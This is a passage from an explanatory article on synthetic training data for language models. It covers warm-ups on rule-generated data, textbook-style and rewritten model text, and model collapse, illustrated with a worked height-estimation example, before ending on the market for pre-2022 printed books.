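| Many tokens per weight | 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens; 1% on the warm-up | No improvement in loss or on a set of 22 benchmarks |

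The result for scarce text is the most surprising, because artificial data should help most there. Training again on the same 100 million tokens still worked better than training on new program-generated data. A few warm-ups on artificial data raised benchmark scores at the smallest budgets, but a control that warmed up on a different collection of web text gained about as much.

Stern and colleagues also found a reason why earlier studies had reported gains. They reproduced one in which the grids lowered perplexity by 5.4%, then changed the scale of the random numbers that the network's token representations start from. This improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0% and eliminated its disadvantage. When the warm-up was given extra compute instead of part of the text budget, it helped models trained on only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but not those trained on a billion. Models also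 forgot the artificial task once they moved on to text. Mixing the task in throughout training prevented this but didn't significantly improve their predictions of text.

The two papers don't quite contradict each other, because Stern and colleagues didn't test the sorting and merging puzzles that had worked best for Jiang and colleagues. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights after the warm-up, the gains disappeared, which shows that the warm-up had taught the network something and hadn't merely changed the size of the weights. But a baseline with better starting weights might still have caught up, and the 45% saving in text is doubtful until somebody runs that comparison. In these experiments, rule-generated data was at most a small addition to natural text.

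### Text written by models

Language models can produce text on any subject and in large quantities. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times the size of Llama 3's training text.

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to use such text in place of a huge web collection. In 2023, researchers trained phi-1 on human-written code filtered for educational value and on textbook passages and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Cargnelutti and colleagues cite phi-1 as evidence that textbook-like data can reduce the amount of data a model needs. Being able to generate more of it is useful because so few human-written textbooks exist. But GPT-3.5 could explain programming because it had learned from explanations written by people.

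Rewriting web pages depends on human text more directly. A developer might give a model a rambling forum thread about a punctured tyre and ask for a clear explanation, or for questions with answers. Arcee's data supplier and NVIDIA have each produced trillions of tokens this way. The new version contains information from the thread, anything the model added from its own training, and any mistakes it introduced. Training on it is much like training on the thread again, which helps up to a point, and the better wording may help too.

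New information has to come from outside the model, for example from a check. Suppose one in every 1,000 programs a model writes for some task passes a strict set of tests. Keeping only that one adds about 10 bits of information from the tests, which the model didn't have because it couldn't tell in advance which attempt would work. No comparable test exists for an essay on the causes of a war, and asking another language model to judge it mostly brings in more of what people have already written.

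Villalobos and colleagues report that artificial data has worked well in mathematics, programming and games, where programs can check the output, but that the evidence for ordinary language is much less clear. In mathematics, for example, DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry, a system for geometry problems, entirely on data generated by software. Artificial data is therefore partly a new source in subjects where it can be reliably checked, whereas rewritten pages reuse human text.

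### Model collapse

Training on model-written text could also do harm. In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each model trains on the output of the one before, the text becomes more uniform and less realistic with each generation, a process known as model collapse. Rare features of the text disappear first. If a phrase occurs once in every 1,000 sentences on average, a random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not containing it, and a model trained on that sample can't pass it on.

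Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that this happens when artificial data replaces the real data, and that adding it to the real data avoids the collapse. A simple case shows the difference. Suppose a researcher estimates people's average height from $N$ measurements with variance $\sigma^2$. She then invents $N$ heights based on her estimate, makes a new estimate, and repeats. If she throws away the old data each time, chance errors pile up, and after $n$ estimates the expected squared error is

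$$\frac{n\sigma^2}{N}$$

If she keeps everything, each new batch is a smaller part of the total, and the expected squared error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

After ten estimates, the squared error has grown tenfold in the first case and by 55% in the second.

Developers are closer to the second case, because they still have the web archives from before ChatGPT. Collapse of the kind that Shumailov and colleagues described therefore seems unlikely as long as developers keep using that text, even though AI-written pages are now common on the web. But the invented heights in the example never made the estimate better than the original measurements did, so training can avoid collapse without gaining information from artificial data.

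The calculation also covers only chance errors. If the invented heights were always a centimetre too tall, the tenth estimate would be 9 centimetres too high if she discarded the old data and about 2 if she kept it, and even then the error would keep growing slowly. Language models have systematic biases, such as overusing certain words and a tendency towards tidy answers, so keeping the human text slows the spread of these biases but doesn't stop it.

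Worries about model collapse have helped create a market for older printed books. ISBNdb, a book-database company, offers to find AI developers between 1,000 and a million printed books, and advertises those from before 2022 as free of AI writing, according to Jacobs in *AI firms are quietly buying and destroying millions of printed books*. Booksellers have noticed a surge in bulk orders for seemingly random titles. Nobody has confirmed that the buyers are AI companies, and ISBNdb is promoting its own service. Developers already have older web text, so any who buy printed books as training data probably also want text that was never put online.
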